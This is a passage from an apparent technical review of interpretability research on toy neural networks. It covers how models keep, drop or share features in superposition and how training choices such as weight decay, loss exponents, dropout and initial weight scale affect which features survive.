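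Kept features interfere with one another. Guo and colleagues treat the kept directions as random, so the squared overlap between two of them averages about 1/m. With E features present, the variance of the interference is about (4/3)(E/m). Most features are absent from any given input, and interference could make them appear present. A negative bias prevents this if it is large enough to offset nearly all the interference. Its best size is about √(2 log(n/E)) standard deviations of the interference, where log is the natural logarithm.

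The bias also lowers the outputs for features that are present. Slightly longer directions correct some of that error, and the rest makes up most of the cost of keeping a feature. If the model keeps all n features, the cost of each is about

(2/3)(E²/(nm)) log(n/E)

This cost falls as the width grows. For 10,000 features with 50 present, the two costs are equal at a width of about 132. But the model should still drop some features at that width, because each extra feature also adds interference to all the features already kept. Including this effect doubles the width required:

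m* ≈ E log(n/E)

The formula gives 265 for the main experiment. It strictly applies only when E is large and n is far larger than E, and its constant depends on how the feature values are distributed. A more exact numerical version of the theory closely matched the critical widths of the trained models.

The critical width depends much more on how many features are present at once than on how many exist. With 50 features present, a hundredfold increase in the total, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, raises the estimated width from 265 to 495. With the total fixed at 10,000, doubling the number present from 50 to 100 raises it from 265 to 461. The formula has the same form as the one for the width that sparse optimisation needs to recover features exactly.

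Bal's models are too small for the formula to be precise, but they fit it. The model with 160 equally important features, each present in 1 per cent of inputs, had an average of 1.6 features present at a time, which gives an estimated critical width of about 7. It had 20 dimensions and kept every feature. The 32-feature model also had an average of 1.6 features present, and its estimated critical width is about 5. It had 8 dimensions but still dropped 10 features, probably because of their low importance.

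### How the loss changes at the critical width

Well below the critical width, the dropped features account for most of the loss. The total loss is close to (4/3)(E/n), which is proportional to E and falls only slowly as the layer widens. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference. It grows roughly with the square of E and is inversely proportional to the width. The trained models followed both patterns.

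In the best possible solution, a dropped feature's bias equals the feature's average value, but in the trained models it usually settled below zero, so the models always output zero for that feature. Guo and colleagues explain that the bias receives no training signal when the ReLU outputs zero, so it stays where it is. For features this rare, the extra loss is negligible.

### Does a model drop the rarest features or the most frequent?

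In real data some features are far more common than others. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to i^−ε. At ε = 0 all features are equally frequent, and a larger ε makes the frequencies more uneven. The narrow models were more likely to keep the frequent features, and the rarest features were the last to get directions. Uneven frequencies raised the critical width but lowered the loss.

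A more frequent feature also received a larger share of the dimensions, but its direction was slightly shorter than those of the other kept features. It was subject to less interference, so it needed a smaller bias and less extra length to compensate. Among kept features, therefore, a longer direction does not mean a larger share of the dimensions.

The clear split between kept and dropped features held only up to an ε of about 1. At an ε of 2, feature lengths fell gradually from the most frequent feature to the rarest, with no gap separating the features into two groups. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar law with an exponent near 1, so some kinds of real data may not produce a clear split.

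Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, reports an apparently opposite result. Jain trained models with five features in two dimensions, using eight random seeds per setting. When all the features were equally important but differed in frequency, the models dropped the most frequent ones and stored the others in superposition. Jain had not expected this and offered no firm explanation.

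Model size alone cannot explain the conflict, because Elhage and colleagues also trained models with five equally important features in two dimensions. They kept four of the features present in 5 per cent of inputs each and varied the frequency of the fifth. When the fifth feature was more common than the others, their directions moved farther from its direction. When it was about 2.5 times rarer, the model dropped it and arranged the other four in opposite pairs.

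| Experiment | Features and dimensions | Frequencies | Features dropped first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, ε = 0.2 | 10,000 features, many widths | About 0.08 to 0.5 per cent of inputs | The rarest |
| Elhage and colleagues | 5 features, 2 dimensions | 5 per cent for four features, varied for the fifth | The fifth, once it was about 2.5 times rarer |
| Jain | 5 features, 2 dimensions | Uneven, with no figures given | The most frequent |

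A more likely explanation is that some of Jain's features were very common. A commenter on Jain's post argued that frequent features interfere with others most often, so leaving one out makes room for several rarer ones. The two-feature calculation shows when this can happen.

Suppose that two dimensions hold two opposite pairs, so the model must leave one of the five features out. It can pair feature B with either a common feature A or a rarer feature C. Leaving out A causes a larger error from dropping, but it also means that B shares its dimension with a feature that is present less often. If all the features are equally important, leaving out A is cheaper when

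3(p_A + p_C) + 4p_B > 4

where each p is the probability that the feature is present. If the three frequencies are nearly equal, the balance tips at about 40 per cent. For example, if A is present in 50 per cent of inputs and B and C in 40 per cent, leaving out A costs 0.1575 and leaving out C costs 0.1600. At frequencies of around 5 per cent, leaving out the rarer feature is clearly better, as Elhage and colleagues found. The calculation compares only two simple codes, so 40 per cent is a rough boundary.

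Another commenter, Jake Ward, suggested that the bias can stand in for a feature that is almost always present, which could add to the effect. If a feature is always present with a value between 0 and 1, the bias can supply its average, and the model loses only the variation around that average. Dropping the feature then adds 0.083 to the loss, compared with 0.104 for a feature present in half of the inputs.

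Jain objected that the models did not behave this way when the features also differed in importance. But in one of those settings, the most frequent features were also the most important, which would have protected them.

Training failures could also have contributed. Elhage and colleagues found models with two hidden dimensions hard to train and kept the best of several runs, while Jain reports all eight. But random failures would not affect the most frequent features in particular. The earlier explanation remains unconfirmed without Jain's frequencies, but it would be easy to test. If it is right, the same model should drop the rarest features first when every feature is present in fewer than 10 per cent of inputs.

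### Features that occur together

The experiments so far used independent features. Elhage and colleagues also trained models on pairs of features that were always present or absent together, although their values varied separately. The models represented the two features in a pair at right angles if there was room, and otherwise side by side, so that interference from one feature raised the output for the other when both were present. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions.

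When space was even tighter, the model merged correlated pairs, keeping one direction for the sum of the two features and dropping the difference between them. In a model with three such pairs in two dimensions, all six features had separate directions when each pair was present in fewer than about 5 per cent of inputs. One pair merged at 5 to 15 per cent, and all three had merged by 25 per cent. A merged pair is only partly lost, since the model can still detect the pair but cannot recover the strength of each feature.

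*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tests correlations from real text. The features are 10,000 common words, and each input records which of them appear in a passage from Wikipedia. The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare for the model to give them nearly independent directions. When the model received one of these words alone, it recovered almost none of the word's variance. On real passages it recovered more than half, because related words supplied part of the signal. For 81 per cent of the passages containing "Beatles", the model's output for that word was more accurate than when it received the word alone.

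A test that presents one feature at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that the model had dropped "Beatles". But recovering the word from a typical passage does not show that the model recorded the word itself, because part of the signal for "Beatles" comes from its usual context. A passage about the band that never mentions its name would help distinguish the word's own signal from the signal its context produces. In such passages, the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal from the context.

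The effect of correlations also depends on the width. The same paper trained models on 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, so that neighbours tended to occur together, as January and February do in text. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle in the same order. With 6 to 10 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension. The narrow models thus relied on the correlations to represent the features, whereas the wider ones used the ReLU to remove interference.

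Correlations between features can raise the critical width rather than lower it. Guo and colleagues found this when they made some inputs contain many more features than others, without linking particular features or changing the average number per input. The critical width rose because interference is worst in inputs with many features. They expect the effect to reverse in the extreme case where all the features occur only together, because one direction would then be enough to record whether they were present.

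## Toy-model experiments on the training objective

The toy models so far differed mainly in their data and width. Changing other training choices, such as the loss formula or the penalty on large weights, can turn a model that keeps nearly all its features into one that drops most of them.

### Weight decay

Weight decay makes every weight slightly smaller at each training step. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used it to control how many features a toy autoencoder keeps. Alongside the usual step that lowers the loss, they changed each feature's direction as follows:

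Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηγWᵢ, if γ ≥ 0

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηγWᵢ(1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1), if γ < 0

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and γ is the strength of the decay. A positive γ shortens every direction by the same proportion, while a negative γ moves every direction's length towards 1.

The models had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, and each input contained one feature on average. The features' frequencies followed a power law, and γ ranged from −1 to 1. Liu and colleagues counted a feature as kept if its direction was longer than 1/2. The exact cut-off hardly mattered because most lengths were close to 0 or 1.

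At low weight decay, the models kept nearly every feature. At high weight decay, they kept about one feature per dimension, so a model with a width of 100 kept about 100 of the 1,000 features. The most frequent features were the most likely to be kept. This pattern held for every frequency distribution tested.

A shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the dropping. For 1,000 equally frequent features with an average of one present at a time, the critical width is only about 7, although uneven frequencies raise it. Dropping features also made the models worse at their task. When features were rare, the models that kept nearly all of them had much lower losses. But lower loss wasn't the only reason those models kept so many features, because a negative γ lengthens directions by itself.

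A simplified calculation shows why decay removes rare features first. Suppose a feature is present with probability p, takes values between 0 and 2, and suffers no interference. If its direction has length s, its expected loss is (4/3)p(1 − s²)². Under plain gradient descent, this loss lengthens the direction at a rate of (16/3)ps(1 − s²), while decay shortens it at a rate of γs. The two balance when

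s² = 1 − 3γ/(16p)

If p is below 3γ/16, no positive length satisfies this equation and the direction shrinks to zero. With γ = 0.01, that would happen to any feature present in fewer than about 0.19 per cent of inputs. This cut-off doesn't apply to Liu and colleagues' models, because they used an optimiser that rescales the gradients. But decay still acts on their models at every step, while the loss can lengthen a feature's direction only when the feature appears in the data.

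Whether a model drops features or represents them in shared dimensions also affects how much a wider layer helps. In the models that dropped many features, most of the loss came from those features, so the benefit of widening the layer depended on how common the next few features it could represent were. In the models that shared dimensions, each doubling of the width halved the loss when feature frequencies were fairly even. Liu and colleagues also report this trend for several language models.

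### Squared error and higher powers

The formula for the loss can have as large an effect as weight decay. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) studies a network that has to compute a function of its features instead of copying them. The network receives 100 numbers, each of which is zero in 98 per cent of inputs and otherwise random between −1 and 1, and must output the ReLU of each. It has only 50 hidden neurons, each with a ReLU activation, and a linear readout.

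If each neuron handled one function, the network could compute 50 of the 100. Networks trained on squared error did this, computing half the functions almost perfectly and ignoring the others. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raised the errors to the power of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 instead of squaring them, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well.

The experiments measured how unevenly the errors were spread across the 100 functions by dividing the standard deviation of the errors by their mean. A network that computed half the functions perfectly and failed equally on the rest would score 1. Training on squared error gave a score of 0.999, and training with the higher exponents gave scores between 0.028 and 0.046. These scores varied by at most 0.003 between random starts.

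Higher exponents have this effect because dropping a feature causes a few large errors, while sharing causes many small ones. For example, an error of 1 in one output and an error of 0.1 in each of 100 outputs both give a sum of squares of 1. The sum of fourth powers is still 1 for the single large error, but only 0.01 for the hundred small ones.

In a July 2026 post on toy models of superposition, Linda and Phil worked through a case small enough to solve exactly. Three features share two dimensions, each input contains exactly one feature, which has a value of 1, and the readout is linear with no biases. If the model gives two features their own dimensions and drops the third, it makes no error on two of the three possible inputs and an error of 1 on the third. The average squared error is therefore 1/3.

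If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, the best readout gives 2/3 for the feature that is present and −1/3 for each of the others. Every output is then wrong by 1/3, so the squared error is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, the same as for dropping a feature. If errors are raised to the fourth power instead, dropping still gives 1/3, but sharing gives 3 × (1/3)⁴, or about 0.037.

Linda and Phil suspect that the tie under squared error holds for any arrangement of directions that uses all the dimensions, as long as only one feature is present at a time. Standard linear algebra confirms this. Writing n features into m dimensions and reading them back with the best linear readout projects the input onto an m-dimensional subspace, and the average squared error is (n − m)/n for every such projection. Squared error therefore doesn't favor either sharing or dropping in this linear model, so other influences,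 such as noise or the starting weights, can determine the outcome.

Linear toy models trained on squared error did not settle into a consistent arrangement of features. Training on the fourth power of the error instead spread the feature directions apart. But replacing squared error didn't always stop models from dropping features. With four or five features in two dimensions, models trained on binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no outputs, represented two features and dropped the others.

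Shi and colleagues point out that squared error did produce sharing in the toy autoencoders of the previous section. A likely reason is that those models apply a ReLU after the readout, which removes negative interference. With that ReLU, sharing would cause no error in the example with three directions. In the network with 50 neurons, the ReLU comes before the readout, so nothing removes the interference that the readout adds.

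### How the network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how features share neurons in the network trained on fourth powers. Each feature strongly activates its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 features. A feature also has a slightly negative effect on all the other neurons, which their ReLUs remove if no other feature is active. The readout then identifies the feature from its combination.

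To test this explanation, researchers moved the activations produced by one feature to the neurons belonging to another. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output was then the one for the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from the list of neuron combinations and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a combination, one for neurons outside it, and one scale for the readout. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for a network that computed 50 functions perfectly and ignored the rest.

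The choice of combinations mattered little as long as they didn't overlap much. Randomly chosen combinations gave 1.9 times the trained network's loss, while evenly distributed combinations, adjusted to reduce their overlaps, gave 1.12 times.

Even here, an active feature sends some signal to the outputs of other features through the neurons they share. The network limits this interference by making all its outputs too small, on average about 0.8 times the correct value, so it computes every function only approximately.

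### An earlier claim that failed

Braun and colleagues had introduced a version of this task in 2025. Their network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, even when trained with squared error. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computed 50 functions perfectly and ignored the other 50. They took this as evidence that the neurons were computing more functions than their number would normally allow.

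Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the lower loss to a side effect of the design. The original network first wrote the 100 features along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. It also had a residual connection, a path that carries the input past the neurons and adds it to their output. Because the random directions overlapped slightly, this path leaked a little of each feature into the outputs of the others. To reach a low loss, the neurons had to correct for the leaks, which is equivalent to learning the target

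y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes how the features mix. The second term is linear, and a network with 50 neurons can reduce the loss by fitting part of it without computing any additional ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the advantage over the simple network disappeared. It also disappeared when they trained a network with M and then continued training without it. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point. The learned weights also lay mostly along the 50 directions in which M had its largest eigenvalues, as they would if the network were fitting M. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single runs without error bars, and that no one has fully explained the original network.

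Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore removed the residual connection before they changed the exponent. Without it, squared error still led the network to ignore half the functions. Heimersheim is an author of all three studies, so this was partly a self-correction. It also shows that a low loss is weak evidence that a network has kept every feature. Errors on individual features and tests like moving activations between neurons are more informative.

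### Sharing when there is room for every feature

In the cases so far, features shared neurons or dimensions because there were too few for each feature to have its own. But in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that features can share a neuron even when the layer has enough neurons for all of them. They call this incidental polysemanticity, since a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Either a sparsity penalty or noise in the activations can cause it.

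*Incidental polysemanticity*, a longer report on the same work, explains how this happens with a sparsity penalty. The model is a toy autoencoder with 256 features, between 256 and 4,096 hidden neurons, and no biases. Each input contains exactly one feature. The sparsity penalty adds λ times the total size of the hidden activations to the loss.

Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. While the length of its weight vector, ‖Wᵢ‖, is below 1, the reconstruction loss makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, and the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as ‖Wᵢ‖ approaches 1, until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

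Two features have a 1 in m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron, where m is the number of neurons. If these two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses its weight on that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference and both features stay. This gives an expected number of shared neurons of about

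n²/(4m)

for n features. With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and the trained models followed it closely. To make even one shared neuron unlikely, the number of neurons would have to approach the square of the number of features.

The penalty does not separate two features that share a neuron in this way. Each input contains only one feature, so the total activation is the same whether or not another feature uses the same neuron. The loss is also the same, so the starting weights determine which solution the model reaches.

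This argument depends on the two features never occurring together. A commenter on the report predicted that sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared in the same input. The team agreed that the result depends on this assumption, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They had not yet tested how often features would have to occur together for sharing to fall.

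With a stronger penalty, the same kind of loss can make a model drop features. Suppose a feature has its own neuron, an importance of I and a value of 1 when present. Each time the feature appears, keeping it with a direction of length s adds I(1 − s²)² + λs to the loss, while dropping it adds I. Keeping it can give a lower loss only if I is greater than about 0.92λ. The penalty therefore removes features below a threshold of importance, as Elhage and colleagues suggested, even when the layer has plenty of room.

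Unlike in the calculation for weight decay, the feature's frequency doesn't affect whether it is worth keeping under an activation penalty. The penalty applies only when the feature is active, so rarity reduces the penalty and the benefit of keeping the feature by the same factor. With an activation penalty, the network would thus keep a rare but important feature, such as "reports a poisoning", that it might drop under weight decay.

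*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found a similar trade-off in trained models. Too weak a penalty left more neurons responding to several features, while too strong a penalty harmed task performance. Starting the biases at negative values, with no penalty, gave a lower loss than the best penalised model and about as little sharing of neurons between features. The starting point can therefore determine whether features share neurons even when the loss stays the same.

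### Noise and dropout

Noise can have the same effect as a sparsity penalty because a feature that depends on many neurons picks up noise from all of them. When Linda trained networks to hold more small circuits than they had neurons, adding noise to the input made the networks use far fewer neurons for each circuit. They used nearly as few as possible, though Linda had expected a compromise because spreading each circuit over several neurons makes the circuits easier to tell apart. Linda and Phil attribute the result to squared error, which does little to oppose the effect of the noise.

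Dropout adds noise during training to reduce overfitting, by setting a random selection of hidden activations to zero at each step. *Superposition and Dropout* reports that with five features in two dimensions, toy autoencoders trained with dropout never kept more than four features, even when the features were rare enough for a model trained without it to keep all five. The four features formed two opposite pairs, each lined up with a single hidden unit.

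The proposed explanation is that dropout is more likely to damage a feature spread over more units. If dropout removes each activation with probability q, a feature spread over k units stays intact with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. At q = 0.15, that is 85 per cent for a feature on one unit and 44 per cent for one spread over five. Dropout therefore penalises arrangements that use many units per feature, including those that represent the most features.

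With 20 features in 5 dimensions, dropout again reduced sharing among rare features. But when the features were common and differed in importance, dropout increased sharing, and the less important features, which the ordinary model dropped, received short vectors. This may be because dropout already disturbs the most important features, so the model stores them less strongly and a little extra interference does less harm, though the post describes this reasoning as mostly speculative.

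Models trained with dropout also had higher losses, and longer training did not close the gap. Slow learning alone can't explain the reduced sharing, because a model without dropout that stopped training at the same loss still had much more sharing.

### Small training sets

The toy models so far received new random inputs throughout training, whereas real networks learn from a limited set of examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy autoencoder on fixed sets of different sizes, with every input rescaled to the same length. The data had 10,000 equally important features, each present in one input in a thousand, and the model had only two hidden dimensions.

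With a small training set, the feature directions formed no recognisable pattern, but the hidden activations for the training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon, one for each example. The model had stored the examples themselves in superposition. In the clinic example, the equivalent would be a network that recognises the particular letters in its training set but has no general way to represent French or dogs.

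With a large training set, the model represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995, as expected so far below the critical width. At intermediate training set sizes, the directions followed no clear pattern, and the loss on new data rose before falling again as the set grew, an effect known as double descent.

Adam Jermyn reproduced these results, though his models switched to storing features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither Jermyn nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. Jermyn also varied how rare the features were and found that the models began to learn them once each feature had appeared in about ten training examples. Changing the strength of weight decay did not change this threshold. Wider models followed this pattern less exactly, so the number of appearances may not fully explain when models begin to learn features.

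A model may therefore fail to represent a rare feature because it has seen too few examples, even if the feature would be worth keeping. Repeated examples can also displace features. When Jermyn included one example five times in a set of 30,000, the model represented that example as a direction alongside four features and no longer represented the fifth feature.

### Training a model to suppress a feature

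The training objective can also penalize a feature directly. In the experiment introduced earlier, Samanta and colleagues trained a small autoencoder to suppress feature B, whose direction was opposite to feature A's. They added the square of B's output to the usual reconstruction loss for all 16 features.

The usual loss still rewarded the model for reproducing B, but with a sixteenth of the new penalty's weight. If the encoder (the weights that write features into the hidden layer) stays fixed, the model can minimise the combined loss by scaling B's best output down to 1/17 of its size. That would leave B as easy to detect as before, since scaling doesn't change which inputs produce the larger outputs. Training usually went further and lowered B's signal until the output ReLU cut off nearly all of it.

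Across 100 models with fixed encoders, resetting B's bias raised the average detection score (AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing) from 0.505 to 0.815, close to the result given earlier.

The recovery was only partial. The models detected B in 35.5 per cent of inputs that contained it, at a threshold that gave false alarms on about 1 per cent of inputs without it. When Samanta and colleagues added a second trainable layer, resetting the bias raised the score only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression.

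A larger output does not by itself mean that B has returned. Samanta and colleagues also replaced the final ReLU with the absolute value of the signal. B's output rose, but the AUROC fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing, because the output was larger for inputs with only A than for inputs with only B.

When the encoder could also change during suppression, B's direction shrank from its original length of 0.2 to almost nothing, as described earlier, and resetting the bias no longer helped. To find the cause, Samanta and colleagues returned to the models with B suppressed and a fixed encoder. They then let the encoder train under three different conditions, with these results:

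| Outputs included in the loss | B in the inputs | Length of B's direction | AUROC of a linear probe | AUROC of a tree-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 other outputs | As usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The 15 other outputs | Always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | As usual | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs was enough to shrink B's direction almost completely, even with no loss on B's own output. B occurred independently of the other features, so its signal could only disturb their outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, Samanta and colleagues show that this disturbance adds

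(σ²/n) vᵀHv

to the loss. Here v is B's direction, σ² is its variance, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction in the hidden layer. Training shrinks the parts of v to which those outputs respond and leaves the rest alone.

An ordinary loss can therefore penalise a useless feature if the feature interferes with something the network needs. The same formula implies that a useless feature can remain in a direction that doesn't affect any output.

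Some information about B remained even after the direction was shortened. After suppression with a trainable encoder, a probe built from many small decision trees still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. When Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to a tenth of the typical size of the original activations, the probe's score after suppression fell to 0.502, close to chance, while its score before suppression fell only to 0.915.

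## Training experiments with features the labels do not need

Most of the toy models had to reproduce every feature or compute something from it. A classifier only has to output a label, and many properties of its input are irrelevant to that label. If researchers build the data themselves, they know which properties determine the label and can track what happens to the others.

### Shape, texture and colour

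Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained a network to name one of these three features, such as the shape, while the other two varied independently of the label. In a second set of images, small copies of one letter formed a different, large letter, and the label was either the large letter or the small one. The networks were AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers.

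After training, Hermann and Lampinen froze each network and trained a linear decoder to read every feature from the activations of an upper layer. They did the same for an untrained network with random weights. The difference in decoding accuracy shows what training added or removed.

Training made the feature that determined the label easier to decode, unless the decoder could already read it perfectly. It partly suppressed the irrelevant features without removing them. They became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but the decoder still did better than chance (14.3 per cent for the coloured shapes and 4.3 per cent for the letters). This pattern held in both architectures.

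The experiment does not isolate what suppressed the irrelevant features. Hermann and Lampinen used a little weight decay, which can shrink features that do not help reduce the loss. They also narrowed AlexNet's later layers, to 29 units for the coloured shapes and 95 for the letters. Irrelevant features became harder to decode from each of these layers to the next, but so did features in the untrained network, so the architecture accounts for part of the decline. Hermann and Lampinen left the effect of width to later work.

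Another experiment trained a small network on lists of 32 binary numbers. Even when a group of inputs did not help predict the label, a decoder could recover a single input from that group about 80 per cent of the time. Complicated combinations of those inputs were hard to recover. An irrelevant property may therefore survive in the network if it is directly present in the input, but may never appear there if it takes several steps to compute.

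### What an untrained network already contains

A decoder can find a feature that the network never learned. In the untrained AlexNet, a linear decoder identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer and the letters more than 60 per cent of the time. Random weights mix the inputs without necessarily destroying information. For example, a random linear map from 100 numbers to 100 or more others is almost always reversible, and a decoder can learn to reverse enough of it to find the feature.

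Comparing a probe's accuracy before and after training shows whether training made a feature easier or harder to read. Suppose a probe reads texture with 60 per cent accuracy from the untrained network and 40 per cent from the trained one, where chance is 14 per cent. Training has made texture harder to read, although comparing the trained network's score only with chance would suggest that the network had learned texture.

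*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) shows how much this baseline can matter. It applied linear probes to a network that designs drug molecules, testing for properties of 32,054 molecules. For every property, the probes' scores on an untrained copy were within 0.036 of those on the trained network. For drug-likeness, they scored 0.581 on the untrained copy and 0.586 on the trained network. Yet only the trained network could produce good molecules, so the probes did not detect what training had accomplished.

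Untrained networks score poorly on some tests. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in the individual dimensions of three language models. When the models had random weights, it found none of the 175 features tested in two of them and 11 in the third. The method probably explains much of the contrast with probe results, because a probe can combine all the dimensions of a layer to undo random mixing, while this search only finds features that line up with individual dimensions.

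The same baseline can show how much of the whole input a layer retains. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied 13 trained image classifiers. For each convolutional layer, they measured the share of its input's variance that a linear decoder could reconstruct from its output. They then replaced that layer's weights with random ones and repeated the measurement on the same inputs.

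The trained weights preserved less of the input than random weights in 10 of the 13 networks, but usually only slightly. The average difference ranged from a loss of 0.103 in AlexNet to a gain of 0.039 in one version of ResNet-18. Several differences were smaller than 0.01, which Spiridonov and colleagues consider too small to distinguish from the effect of choosing a different decoder.

Training can have a small overall effect because larger effects cancel out. When Spiridonov and colleagues adjusted the random layers so that each unit was active as often as its trained counterpart, the decoder recovered less of the input in all 13 networks, by between 0.008 and 0.089. Copying the directions of the trained weights, but not their strengths, raised recovery in 11 of the 13. In ResNet-50, these two effects were −0.022 and +0.035, and the total effect of training was −0.003.

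A layer therefore seems to lose some detail about its input when its activity is sparse, though the directions it learns usually preserve more than random ones. The measure covers all of the input and gives the most weight to whatever varies most, so it does not show whether the lost detail was relevant to the labels.

### Does training compress the input?

In the information bottleneck theory described earlier, an ideal network discards everything irrelevant to its output. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that ordinary training comes close to this ideal. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes and tracked the mutual information between each hidden layer and the input.

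Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the layers gained information about the labels in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to the randomness of training on small batches of examples, which would make the weights wander at random once the error was low. They believed the compression was largely why networks avoid overfitting.

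Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* and then changed the activation function. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 for large negative inputs and at 1 for large positive ones. The compression phase disappeared with ReLU, which has no upper limit. With tanh, it appeared even when every training step used the whole dataset, so random batches could not have been the cause.

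The original study's method of measuring information explains this. If a layer's activations are continuous numbers that depend only on the input, their mutual information with the input is generally infinite. To get a finite value, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

If a single tanh unit has a weight of 1 and its input follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 9 per cent of its activations fall into the two outermost bins. With a weight of 100, about 99 per cent do, so the bin number indicates little more than the input's sign, and the measured information falls to just over 1 bit. But the exact activation still determines the input, because tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which is enough to produce apparent compression.

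Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks compressed but performed poorly on new data, while others performed well on new data without compressing.

Their last experiment bears most directly on irrelevant features. They trained a linear network with 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the correct output. The network's information about the whole input showed no compression. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while its information about the 30 relevant ones increased. A network can lose information about irrelevant features even when its total information grows, so the total does not reliably show whether the network has dropped a particular feature.

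Even this loss depends on an assumption about noise. To obtain finite values, Saxe and colleagues calculated the information as if they had added random noise to the activations. The irrelevant signals had become weak compared with that noise, but weak signals can still be decodable in a network without it.

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem by using networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such units has 1,024 possible patterns, so its information about the input cannot exceed 10 bits. 10,000 test images are enough to estimate this information reliably, though not for much wider layers.

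They trained 375 of these networks on four datasets. In most of the experiments, information about the input ended at least 25 per cent below its peak, and weight decay often made the drop larger. In one layer of a network trained on handwritten digits, the information fell to slightly above 3.3 bits, the amount needed to tell ten classes apart. By then the layer probably produced roughly one pattern per digit, which would preserve little information about details like the slant of the handwriting.

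So compression does occur in at least some networks. But Nothnagel and Geiger found no consistent link between compression and accuracy on new data, which supports that part of the criticism by Saxe and colleagues. Like tanh units, binary units have fixed limits at both ends, so the result does not show that ReLU networks compress. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which treats language model training as lossy compression, notes that earlier work had not tested whether the two phases occur in such models.

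### Rich and lazy training

Whether a network suppresses irrelevant features also depends on how far training moves it from its random start. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) defines lazy training as learning without changing the internal features, and rich training as learning features relevant to the task. The size of the initial weights, the learning rate and the weights of the output layer affect which kind occurs. With large initial weights, small adjustments can be enough to fit the labels, so the hidden layers stay close to their random start.

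An untrained network already contains many irrelevant features, so a lazily trained one should retain them. In a richly trained network, the relevant features should come to dominate. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) tested this with a task based on two angles. The network received the sine and cosine of each angle and had to output 1 if exactly one of the two sines was positive, so the cosines were irrelevant.

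A network that started with small weights had almost no weight on the cosines after training, but one that started with large weights still projected all four inputs, including the cosines, into its 100 hidden units at random. Only the networks that started with small weights gave correct answers for a range of angles that Brandon and colleagues had left out of training.

However, an input can have "almost no weight" even if training removed nothing. As the formula from Samanta and colleagues implied, the loss shrinks only the parts of an irrelevant input's direction that affect the output. In a linear network with 100 hidden units and one output, the loss can change that direction along only one of its 100 dimensions at each step. In their own linear example, Brandon and colleagues find that training leaves the weights from irrelevant inputs unchanged.

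Rich training can therefore suppress an irrelevant input by strengthening the relevant ones. If all the weights start at around 0.01 and the relevant ones grow to around 1, the irrelevant signal ends up about 100 times weaker than the relevant one. In a lazily trained network, the two signals remain similar in size. A decoder that can amplify weak signals may find the irrelevant input in both networks, but a little noise would hide it in the richly trained one. Weight decay would also shrink the irrelevant input's weights.

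Retaining every feature has drawbacks. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), lazily trained networks needed more training examples than richly trained ones to judge whether symbols were equal, and their performance depended heavily on the number of input dimensions.

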